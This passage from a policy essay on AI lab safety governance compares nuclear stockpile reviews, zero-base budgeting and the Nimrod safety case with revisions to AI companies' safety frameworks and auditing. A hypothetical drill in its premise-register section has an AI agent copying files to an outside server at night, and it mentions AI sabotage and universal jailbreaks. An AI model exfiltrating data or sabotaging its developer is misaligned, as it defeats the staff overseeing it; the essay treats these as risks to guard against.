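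However, the assessment is closer to an update than to a re-derivation. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains that the assessment checks each year whether the weapons still meet the standards of their original certification, and does not certify them again. Red team members could question employees without telling managers in advance, but they had no separate budget and could not run experiments. Shalles adds that the reports on each weapon contain no original information and that nobody performs calculations specially for them.

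In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*, a former head of weapons physics says that confidence in the weapons now comes from the annual assessment. That confidence depends on the inspections, experiments and simulations that the assessment draws together, and a director's signature would mean little without them. Similarly, an AI laboratory executive who signs off on a safety strategy without fresh tests of its premises would be vouching for old evidence.

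The stockpile once had something very close to a redo. In 1996 and 1997 two independent teams re-examined the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Each team studied the entire design and its history of tests and inspections. The government did not continue this "dual revalidation", and smaller, less formal reviews that seemed less cumbersome took its place. In 2008 the laboratories and the government restored part of the idea by setting up the assessments in which Livermore and Los Alamos each model the other's weapons with their own methods. So even a well-funded organisation with an obvious hazard can let a lighter review replace a demanding one.

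The National Academies also collected examples of what outsiders contributed. At Sandia, a British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety system that in-house reviewers had missed. In another case, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The laboratories chose these examples themselves, so the examples do not show how often outsiders help. Each laboratory takes part in roughly 800 reviews a year, and a few successes among so many could be luck.

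The Air Force and Navy did not always carry out the measures reviewers recommended, perhaps because of cost or other priorities. In one case, a production team was unwilling to pay for a full correction because the review had not been rigorous enough to convince it.

How the teams meet also affects what they achieve. In a contest to design a new warhead, the rival teams criticised each other's designs in a large meeting that included officials from the departments of defence and energy. Both designs improved, but the meeting left lasting resentment at the laboratories. The yearly cross-assessments cause less trouble because no team wins and no funding depends on them. The National Academies recommend that competing teams be able to answer technical criticism before anyone presents the results to outsiders. The same order would suit the comparison in step 6, as long as the board still receives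 the written explanations.

The committee also raised some observers' fear that Los Alamos and Livermore would lose their independence as they shared more staff, computer codes and methods. The same concern applies to two strategy teams at an AI laboratory. If they rely on the same model to gather evidence and draft their text, they may reach the same conclusion because they share the model's errors.

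### Zero-base budgeting

Governments have tried starting from nothing on a much larger scale, with poor results. In zero-base budgeting, an agency has to justify all of its spending each time, including programmes that have run for decades. The US Department of Agriculture attempted this in 1962. For *Comprehensive Versus Incremental Budgeting in the Department of Agriculture* (1965), Aaron Wildavsky and Arthur Hammann interviewed the officials who had done the work. They estimated that at least 1,000 administrators had spent an average of 30 hours a week on it for six weeks, or at least 180,000 hours in total. The officials could credit the exercise with only a few small changes, and much of their effort had gone into justifying programmes that the law required anyway.

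Jimmy Carter introduced the method in Georgia in the early 1970s, when he was governor. In *Zero-Base Budgeting in Georgia State Government* (1978), Thomas Lauth found that budgeting there had remained largely incremental. Officials still took the previous year's spending as their base and concentrated on what they wanted to add. Agencies had filled in the new forms without changing how they decided. The volume of paperwork made this more likely. Robert Anthony, a Harvard accounting professor, calculated in 1977 that Georgia's agencies produced some 11,000 proposals, and that a governor who read them for four hours a day over two months would have about a minute for each.

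The budgets may have been sensible already, so the lack of change does not prove that the reviews were useless. But if the budgets were not sensible, the reviews were unlikely to show it. The people who ran each programme wrote the case for it and had strong reasons to defend it. They also had to justify everything at once, including what nobody doubted and what nobody had the power to change.

Re-derivation can avoid these faults if it stays small. It covers one strategy, a fresh team writes it, and the board can act on the result. Six people working for six weeks, the time the Solarium teams had, would work about 1,440 hours, less than 1% of the hours the Department of Agriculture spent. Testing the premises would take more work, but a laboratory should already be doing most of it.

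### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably began when fuel reached a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The designers had put the duct close to the fuel system in 1969. Modifications increased the danger by adding another hot duct in 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in 1989.

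Between 2001 and 2005 the Ministry of Defence and its contractor BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the aircraft, a structured argument with evidence that it was acceptably safe. Preparing it was a chance to examine the whole design afresh. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and that the best opportunity to prevent the accident had been lost. Those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this.

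That assumption affected the work at every stage. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and handed the work over without making this clear to the ministry. The ministry's own team later classed the critical fire hazard as improbable, relying on mistaken information. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

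A team can therefore start with a blank page and still only confirm what everyone believes. Asking it to "show that our safeguards are adequate" invites a search for supporting evidence, whereas asking it to "find the most likely way in which our model could cause a disaster" gives it a reason to examine hazards it might otherwise overlook. The team also has to be free to report that it does not know. If the release date depends on a favourable answer, someone will be tempted to mark an open hazard as closed without resolving it.

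### A register of five premises

A premise register is a table that lists the assumptions behind a strategy and, in advance, the evidence that would count against them. It makes both faults less likely because it limits the scope of the work and requires people to state what would prove them wrong. The example below is for an imaginary AI laboratory, and all its figures are invented.

| Premise | Current evidence | Owner | Observation that would refute it | What follows |
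|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our tests detect dangerous abilities before release | Outside experts had two weeks with each of the last three models and found nothing the tests had missed | Head of testing | An outsider gets a model to complete a dangerous task that the tests had rated as beyond it | We assume that our current models have this ability, and release no new model until we have corrected the tests |
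| Staff can stop a misbehaving AI agent before it does serious harm | Staff needed 3 to 9 minutes in the last four drills | Head of operations | Staff need more than 15 minutes in a drill or a real incident | Agents lose access to outside networks the same day |
| Criminals cannot steal our models | Hired attackers failed to copy any model in this year's test | Head of security | Anyone copies part of a model without permission | We train no more capable model until a new team of hired attackers fails |
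| Our filters stop users from getting help with weapons | Hired testers tried for 500 hours and got no complete answer | Head of misuse prevention | Someone finds a method that gets answers to more than 10 of 100 forbidden questions | Only customers we have vetted keep access |
| We can afford to delay a release | Our cash would last nine months without a new product | Chair of the board's audit committee | Our cash would last less than four months, or an executive overrides a safety delay for commercial reasons | Two directors with no financial interest must approve each release |

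Suppose that in the next drill an agent begins copying files to an outside server at night, the alarm goes to someone who is asleep, and staff take 22 minutes to stop the agent. The laboratory does not have to debate whether 22 minutes is "significant", because it set a 15-minute limit when nobody had anything to lose by it. It cuts the agents' network access that day, then re-derives the parts of the strategy that relied on a fast response. When TEPCO received its tsunami estimate, it had no prior agreement on what result would require it to act.

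The last premise concerns the laboratory itself. A strategy that calls for a delay is of little use if the company would go bankrupt while waiting, but this risk is easy to leave out of a safety document because it isn't technical.

The owner of a premise should keep its evidence current and report any observation that refutes it. Someone else should test the premise during a re-derivation, since otherwise the head of testing would be judging their own tests. Someone also needs to check how the premises depend on one another. For example, a thief who has copied a model can remove its filters, so if the third premise fails, the fourth offers no protection against them.

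Doubts about individual premises add up quickly. If a strategy depends on five premises, and each has a 95% chance of being true independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. At 90% each, it falls to 59%. Real premises are rarely independent and the percentages would be guesses, so the calculation should not decide anything by itself. But it shows why a board that feels fairly sure of each premise may have little reason to be sure of the strategy. The best remedy is often a strategy that still works when one premise fails.

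A register can also decay. Owners may choose refuting observations that will never occur, and the register omits any premise that nobody has thought of. The fresh team should therefore write its own list of premises before it sees the register, and the laboratory should compare the two lists.

### The case for leaving the foundations alone

Many sensible people will object that re-deriving a strategy wastes effort and unsettles good rules. Staff and outsiders rely on a strategy partly because it stays the same. An old rule may exist because of an accident that nobody now remembers, and newcomers are the most likely to discard it. Even Solarium's team A, which existed to re-examine policy, thought the main danger inside the United States was a lack of constancy in its security programme.

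The procedure partly answers this objection, because reviewing the strategy does not by itself change it. According to GAO, a nuclear warhead remains certified until someone decertifies or retires it, so the yearly challenge does not suspend its certification. Likewise, the old safety strategy should bind everyone until the board has accepted a written reason to change it. If nobody can find the reason for an old rule, the laboratory can keep it for another cycle while someone searches. If the old and new rules seem equally good, the laboratory should keep the old one, since changing a rule has drawbacks of its own.

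Karnofsky makes a different argument for putting less effort into foundations. He writes that mature risk management could take decades to develop, which is too slow for the pace of AI. He would rather have companies adopt imperfect commitments quickly and revise them often. He thinks critics should focus less on missing justifications and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves its open questions.

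He is probably right that a laboratory should not postpone its first safeguards until it can justify them fully. But his suggestion about open questions is a better test than the number of revisions, and a premise register is one way to apply it. Each entry marked "unknown" is an open question with an owner, and outsiders can see whether it is still open a year later.

The objection is strongest where a laboratory already wants to weaken a rule. Re-derivation then gives it a respectable occasion to do so, and people with an interest in the result will write the explanations. A rewrite from scratch, such as Anthropic's in February 2026, can remove an inconvenient rule as easily as an outdated one.

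## Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A company that loosens a safety rule nearly always gives a reason, and the reason may well be true. Alaska Airlines repeatedly extended its lubrication intervals with the support of expert committees. To judge a revision, a reader has to look beyond the stated reason to the circumstances in which the company changed the rule.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers the most material for distinguishing justified revisions from convenient ones. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, by Williams and Freund's count in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times and gives reasons for most of the changes in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

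| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version: stricter safeguards must be in place before models reach dangerous capabilities; tests every three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months; fewer fixed rules on how to test; new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; end of the promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
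| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | More powers for the trust that appoints most of the directors |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
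| 3.4 | July 2026 | Threshold for automated AI research revised again; complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

### A deadline missed by three days

Version 1.0 required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and version 2.0 lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy updates page that the extra days gave staff time to improve elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. In the changelog, the company also says that the three-month cycle made teams prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

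A critic could say that the company missed a deadline and then moved it. The delay was three days, about 3% of the interval, and a week's grace period would have covered it. The case for doubling the interval therefore rests on the claim about quality. That claim is plausible, since a half-yearly test can be better than a quarterly one if it finds enough additional problems. But the company gave no comparison of what hurried and unhurried tests had found, and it could have kept a short test every three months alongside a full one every six. After the change, the company still had to run a new assessment, regardless of the schedule, whenever effective compute increased fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better training methods.

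Anthropic reported three other shortfalls at the same time:

- Staff had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others they considered better, without updating the policy.
- Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one area had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the danger.

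The company judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It dealt with the missing techniques by tracking such gaps from then on. In the other three cases it changed or clarified the policy, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. Each change may have been right. The sixfold margin, for example, required predictions that nobody knew how to make. But when a company usually resolves a mismatch between its rules and its practice by changing the rules, outsiders should want to see the cases where it changed its practice instead.

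Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the shortfalls, because outsiders would probably never have discovered a three-day overrun. If critics treat every admission as proof of bad faith, companies will stop admitting shortfalls.

### A narrower standard eight days before a launch

The second of the smaller changes is harder to defend. Anthropic's third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, includes a standard for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

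Anthropic argued in the changelog that these threats did not warrant the wider protection. It said the weapons threat required many people to have access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the filters for any question, than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so in its view they added little to the risk. It said the threat from automated AI research came from models sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

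The argument about research is sound within its scope. The argument about weapons has a gap, because if a single thief posts the weights online, everyone gets an unguarded model. Having few possible thieves makes a theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage.

Critics saw the change as weakening the standard just before the company had to meet it. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January to work on the policy, later gave this reading some support. He wrote that people inside the company had disagreed about what the standard meant, and that some thought it covered even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, a goal he considered unrealistic in the time available. So the company had two reasons to narrow the standard. It did not think it needed the protection, and it probably could not have had it ready in time. Both can be true, but the changelog gives only the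 first, and its readers would have judged the revision differently had they known the second.

### What version 3.0 changed

The February 2026 rewrite changed far more than these two revisions did. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied it would stop if the safeguards were not ready.

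| | Content |
|---|---|
| Removed | The implied promise to pause; the ladder of safety levels for future models; protection of weights against state-level thieves as a promise by Anthropic alone; the lower of two thresholds for automated AI research; radiological and nuclear risks |
| Kept | The ASL-3 safeguards already in use; an officer responsible for the policy; a channel for staff to report violations; a yearly outside check of procedure |
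| Added | Risk Reports; a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals; sabotage by AI systems as a category of risk; promises that depend on what competitors do |

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the premises of the original policy and identified which had failed and which had held. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons questions, the ASL-3 safeguards had proved feasible, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

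One was that tests would show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

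Anthropic had also expected dangerous capabilities to lead governments and competitors to act together, but governments moved slowly and came to favour competitiveness and growth. That left the company with requirements it doubted one company could meet. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described SL5, RAND's highest security level, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

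Anthropic came closer to re-derivation than most companies do, since it named its premises and admitted that some were false. But the evidence does not fully match the change. SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, while Anthropic changed SL4, one level lower, from its own promise into a recommendation for the whole industry. Evidence that SL5 is impossible today does not show that SL4 is, although SL4 may still have been too expensive for a company acting alone.

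The ambiguity of the tests could also have supported a stricter rule. If nobody can tell when a model crosses a threshold, one remedy is to add an earlier threshold that is easier to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research. Version 3.4 keeps this wording but does not add the thresholds.

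The timing was also awkward. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case, a written argument that it had identified and mitigated the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and rested on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later version 3.0 of the policy abolished the threshold. The February result cannot have been the original motive, because Karnofsky had begun pushing for a rewrite a year earlier. Anthropic also published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. But by the time it dropped the old rule, the company knew that the rule would soon become a burden.

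### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Karnofsky led the rewrite and takes much of the responsibility for it. He thinks the old policy had design flaws that were damaging safety work, and he would have preferred to correct them sooner. He does not present the rewrite as a reluctant response to politics.

His argument starts from the difficulty of prediction. A binding promise makes the wrong decision harder if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well. Otherwise it makes the right decision harder, and people who think a rule unreasonable start following its wording instead of its purpose. He credits the old policy with a real success, the filters against weapons questions, which needed cooperation from teams across the company and might otherwise have stalled. Its effect on security was more mixed. Staff worked hard to limit how fast data could leave the company's network, perhaps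 neglecting many small, dull repairs that would have protected against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's most troubling observation is that, in risk assessments, he felt enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models were below the higher thresholds or that safeguards were on track. If the company had declared a model over one of those thresholds, its own policy would have required it to halt or slow down, possibly for years. He does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. Still, the same kind of pressure spoiled the Nimrod safety case, where the people classifying the hazards needed a favourable answer.

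He also doubts that a pause by one company would help. He expects a long period in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. A developer that paused during this period would look alarmist, and some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. He concludes that it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, and that people should not presume against a change just because it loosens the policy.

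The principle is hard to dispute, but somebody has to decide which reasons are bad, and under Anthropic's policy the company decides. A rule that resists all change is crude, but it does not depend on the judgement of people with an interest in the answer. Karnofsky replies that the policy was never easy to change, since the rewrite took about a year of effort. That difficulty gives some protection against impulsive changes, but less against a change the leadership has wanted for a year.

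Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more favourable as they studied it. They worry most about the loss of the promise to pause, which had made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect.

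Their concern is weaker because the promise always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second widened this to any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise as binding. Some of them now say that Anthropic made the promise look firmer than it was. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for that impression.

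Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate how much its models added to the risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow.

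This shows only that the old promise was not credible as worded. Williams and Freund suggest some modest binding promises, such as setting minimum staffing for safety goals or requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have made either regardless of what its competitors did.

They also identify a change in the starting point that may matter more than the pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic does not know what its competitors are doing, the weaker safeguards now apply instead of the stronger ones. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor-dependent promises apply.

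Other critics object less to the weaker promises than to how readily Anthropic treats strong regulation as out of reach. If the problem is one of collective action, as Anthropic argues, the company should be pressing hard for laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was not pressing hard enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation that include compulsory risk assessment, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The proposal answers part of the objection, although it came nine months after Anthropic weakened its own rule.

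In the same essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Yet Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic then slowed down on its own. It raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, delayed the start by at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can still hold back without a binding promise. It also weakens the claim that a unilateral slowdown is too dangerous to promise, at least for a delay of this length. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

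### Goals that should not shrink when missed

The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces some of the old promises with public goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky compares this to running, where someone aiming for a personal record will probably run faster than someone aiming for a world record. Missing a goal does not delay training or release. Anthropic relies on embarrassment and managers' annoyance to discourage missed goals.

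Anthropic says that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. The company may still lower a goal because it has learned something about how best to reduce a risk. This is the right distinction, but a company that misses a goal can nearly always point to something it has learned. The distinction would be easier to apply if the company recorded, when it set each goal, what evidence would make that goal no longer worth pursuing.

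Anthropic has so far reported meeting several of its goals. By April 2026 it had launched its planned unconventional security research projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met its target for attacking its own filters. In February it had set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the Roadmap of 19 October has a new goal of producing a policy framework on how fast AI development should go.

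The red-teaming goal was a good one because it had a date and a measurable comparison, and Anthropic had said it was only moderately confident of reaching it. But the company graded the result itself. The goals it met don't show how it behaves when it misses one, and launching a project is much easier than making it work. The most useful feature for an outsider is the archive, which keeps the original wording and target date of each finished or modified goal. Risk Reports must also list changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed.

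### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a major revision in April 2025. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

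Google DeepMind had already made its framework partly conditional in February 2025. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic took a very similar approach a year later when it separated its company plans from its industry recommendations.

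Each clause is reasonable by itself, because a company does little for the world by guarding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere. Together, the clauses could reduce safety in the way that separate departments' decisions did in Rasmussen's account of the Zeebrugge ferry. Suppose that a careless developer releases a dangerous model, OpenAI lowers its safeguards to a level still above that developer's, and Google DeepMind then declines to introduce a protection that OpenAI has dropped. Nobody has broken a framework, but all three companies now offer less protection than before.

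OpenAI's conditions slow this process, and the duty to announce an adjustment would at least make it visible. Anthropic has a clause that works in the opposite direction, under which it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could introduce one like it at comparable cost or less. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

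The companies have also moved in opposite directions on the same hazard. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies could see much the same research, so at least one of the decisions must have depended on something else, such as a different view of what a framework is for. Anthropic's removal of radiological and nuclear risks is harder to assess because version 3.0 gives no explanation for it, as Williams and Freund point out. They guess that Anthropic no longer thinks these risks are likely to be catastrophic.

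### Five tests for a revision

These cases suggest five questions that an outsider can ask about any loosened rule.

1. **Did the company record the reason before the rule became costly?** People find arguments against a rule more easily once it is in their way. A reason that was already on file is much less likely to be an excuse.
2. **Who gained?** A gain for the company proves nothing, because a sensible correction can also save money. It does tell the reader how much evidence to ask for.
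3. **Who outside the company had to agree?** The consent of someone with no share in the gain is worth more than any explanation.
4. **What replaced the rule?** The replacement should guard against the same hazard. A new report may be valuable, but it does not do the work of a limit.
5. **Would the same evidence have led to tightening if it had pointed the other way?** A company that loosens a rule on ambiguous evidence should also be willing to tighten one on ambiguous evidence.

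| Revision | Reason recorded early? | Who gained? | Outside consent? | Replacement | Equally ready to tighten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval, 2024 | No, it came with the overrun | Testing teams, perhaps release schedules | None required | The same duty, half as often | Unclear |
| Insider exclusion, 2025 | No | Anthropic, days before a launch | None required | None at the time | Doubtful |
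| Version 3.0, 2026 | Partly, in the old exception | Anthropic, whose own rules now require a delay in fewer situations | None required | Reports, public goals and promises that depend on competitors | Mixed |
| OpenAI's competitor clause, 2025 | Yes, before any rival had set it off | OpenAI, if a rival is careless | None required | Four conditions | No, it only loosens |

The insider exclusion does worst on these tests. It may still have been correct, since the tests measure how far a reader should trust the company's account, not whether the protection was needed.

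The tests give mixed results for version 3.0. Anthropic wrote down its worry about competitors in 2023 and 2024, long before there was a risk that the rule would stop it. But the exception it recorded then covered particular emergencies, and the new policy makes that exception the normal case. The Risk Reports give outsiders new information, including about models that only the company uses, but they do not replace a general promise to stop. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models where necessary, but only if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. On the last question, Anthropic tightened its safeguards on ambiguous evidence in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. In 2026 it used similar ambiguity as part of its argument for removing thresholds. How readers weigh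 these two decisions will depend on how much they trust the company.

Later events have not resolved this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic activated part of its policy shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026. If this is accurate, the rewritten policy could still produce an unwelcome finding at a commercially sensitive moment, which counts in its favour. But the item is weak evidence because it only relays another outlet's report about the company.

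Revisions of individual thresholds are even harder to judge. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold for automated AI research if it could compress two years of past progress into one. Version 3.1 specified that this meant doubling the progress of AI as a whole, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Both times, Anthropic chose the reading that is harder to reach. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That is believable, and someone with no commercial motive could reach the same definition. But crossing the threshold also triggers some of the company's most demanding duties, so each clarification that raises it postpones them.

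The threshold for novel weapons became harder to meet on capability but easier to meet on damage. In version 3.0 it covered models that significantly help a moderately resourced team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3 a model must be able to replace a scarce world-leading specialist, for a team that may have millions of dollars, but the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can call this a loosening or a tightening without knowing which models meet one definition but not the other. Anthropic could settle this by stating, with each new definition, how its current models would have fared under the old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August has a section on changes to both thresholds, which would be the natural place for such a comparison.

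None of the revisions in the table needed outside consent, so that question has the clearest answer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's mission. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively control the other three. The seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the company's stock market listing. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trust's control.

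A laboratory could change this without giving up the flexibility that Karnofsky wants. It could let its board tighten any rule immediately but require an outside body to agree before it loosens one. The outside body would also have to review any revision that does both, as the change to the weapons threshold did. Otherwise the company would soon learn to avoid review by attaching a small tightening to every concession.

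## Choosing auditors and keeping them independent

Requiring an outside body's approval before a company loosens a rule gives little protection if the company chooses the body's members, pays them and decides what they see. Independent auditors can face the same pressure. Even an auditor with full access may write a lenient report if the company decides who gets the next contract.

### Checking the rules or the reasoning

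Compliance audits are cheaper than substantive ones and cause fewer arguments, because the auditor only has to compare what the company did with a written rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for an outside auditor to check its main procedures this way about once a year. After Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, such an auditor would have checked the company against the narrower standard and could have given it a clean report.

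The policy also calls for outside review of the Risk Reports in some circumstances, and this review is closer to a substantive audit. The reviewers must know AI safety research well, have an incentive to be open and honest, and have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of its reasoning. These are good criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them.

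OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. An auditor who tests a claim can discover that it is false, which a compliance audit might never show. But if the company writes the claims, nobody tests for hazards they leave out.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors both verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would choose their own criteria and examine the whole organisation, including models that only employees use and how executives make safety decisions.

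A laboratory could run a compliance audit every year and a substantive audit at each re-derivation. The fresh team will have just listed the strategy's premises when the substantive audit begins, so the auditors can test those premises instead of working from the company's claims.

### Auditors on the payroll

Internal auditors are employees or contractors who report directly to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have them. The governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued in 2024 that AI developers need them too. They could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that they slow work down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they help only if they can recognise bad practices.

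Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out what such a team might examine. They compare three kinds of audit:

| Subject of the audit | Typical question | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Do the tests reveal dangerous abilities? | Quickly | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Can staff detect misuse and protect the weights? | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
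| Governance | Who can approve a release or override a safeguard? | Slowly | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest that laboratories have started with the more expensive kinds of audit. Developers already commission outside tests of their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Since governance decay happens largely in the areas covered by the bottom row, a laboratory with a small audit budget should probably begin there. Governance audits cost little partly because they need little technical expertise, but an auditor who cannot follow the technical evidence cannot tell whether a committee made a sensible decision, only that it met.

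The paper sees advantages in a mixed team, with an employee as chief audit executive and outside specialists for particular jobs. The employee can see the most sensitive material, and the specialists bring skills and credibility that the company lacks. This arrangement is sensible, but internal auditors who answer to the board can independently check managers but not the board itself, so only an outsider can independently audit a board's decision to approve the safety framework.

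### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should select and pay outside auditors comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

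Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was the 473 plants subject to these private audits around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
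2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
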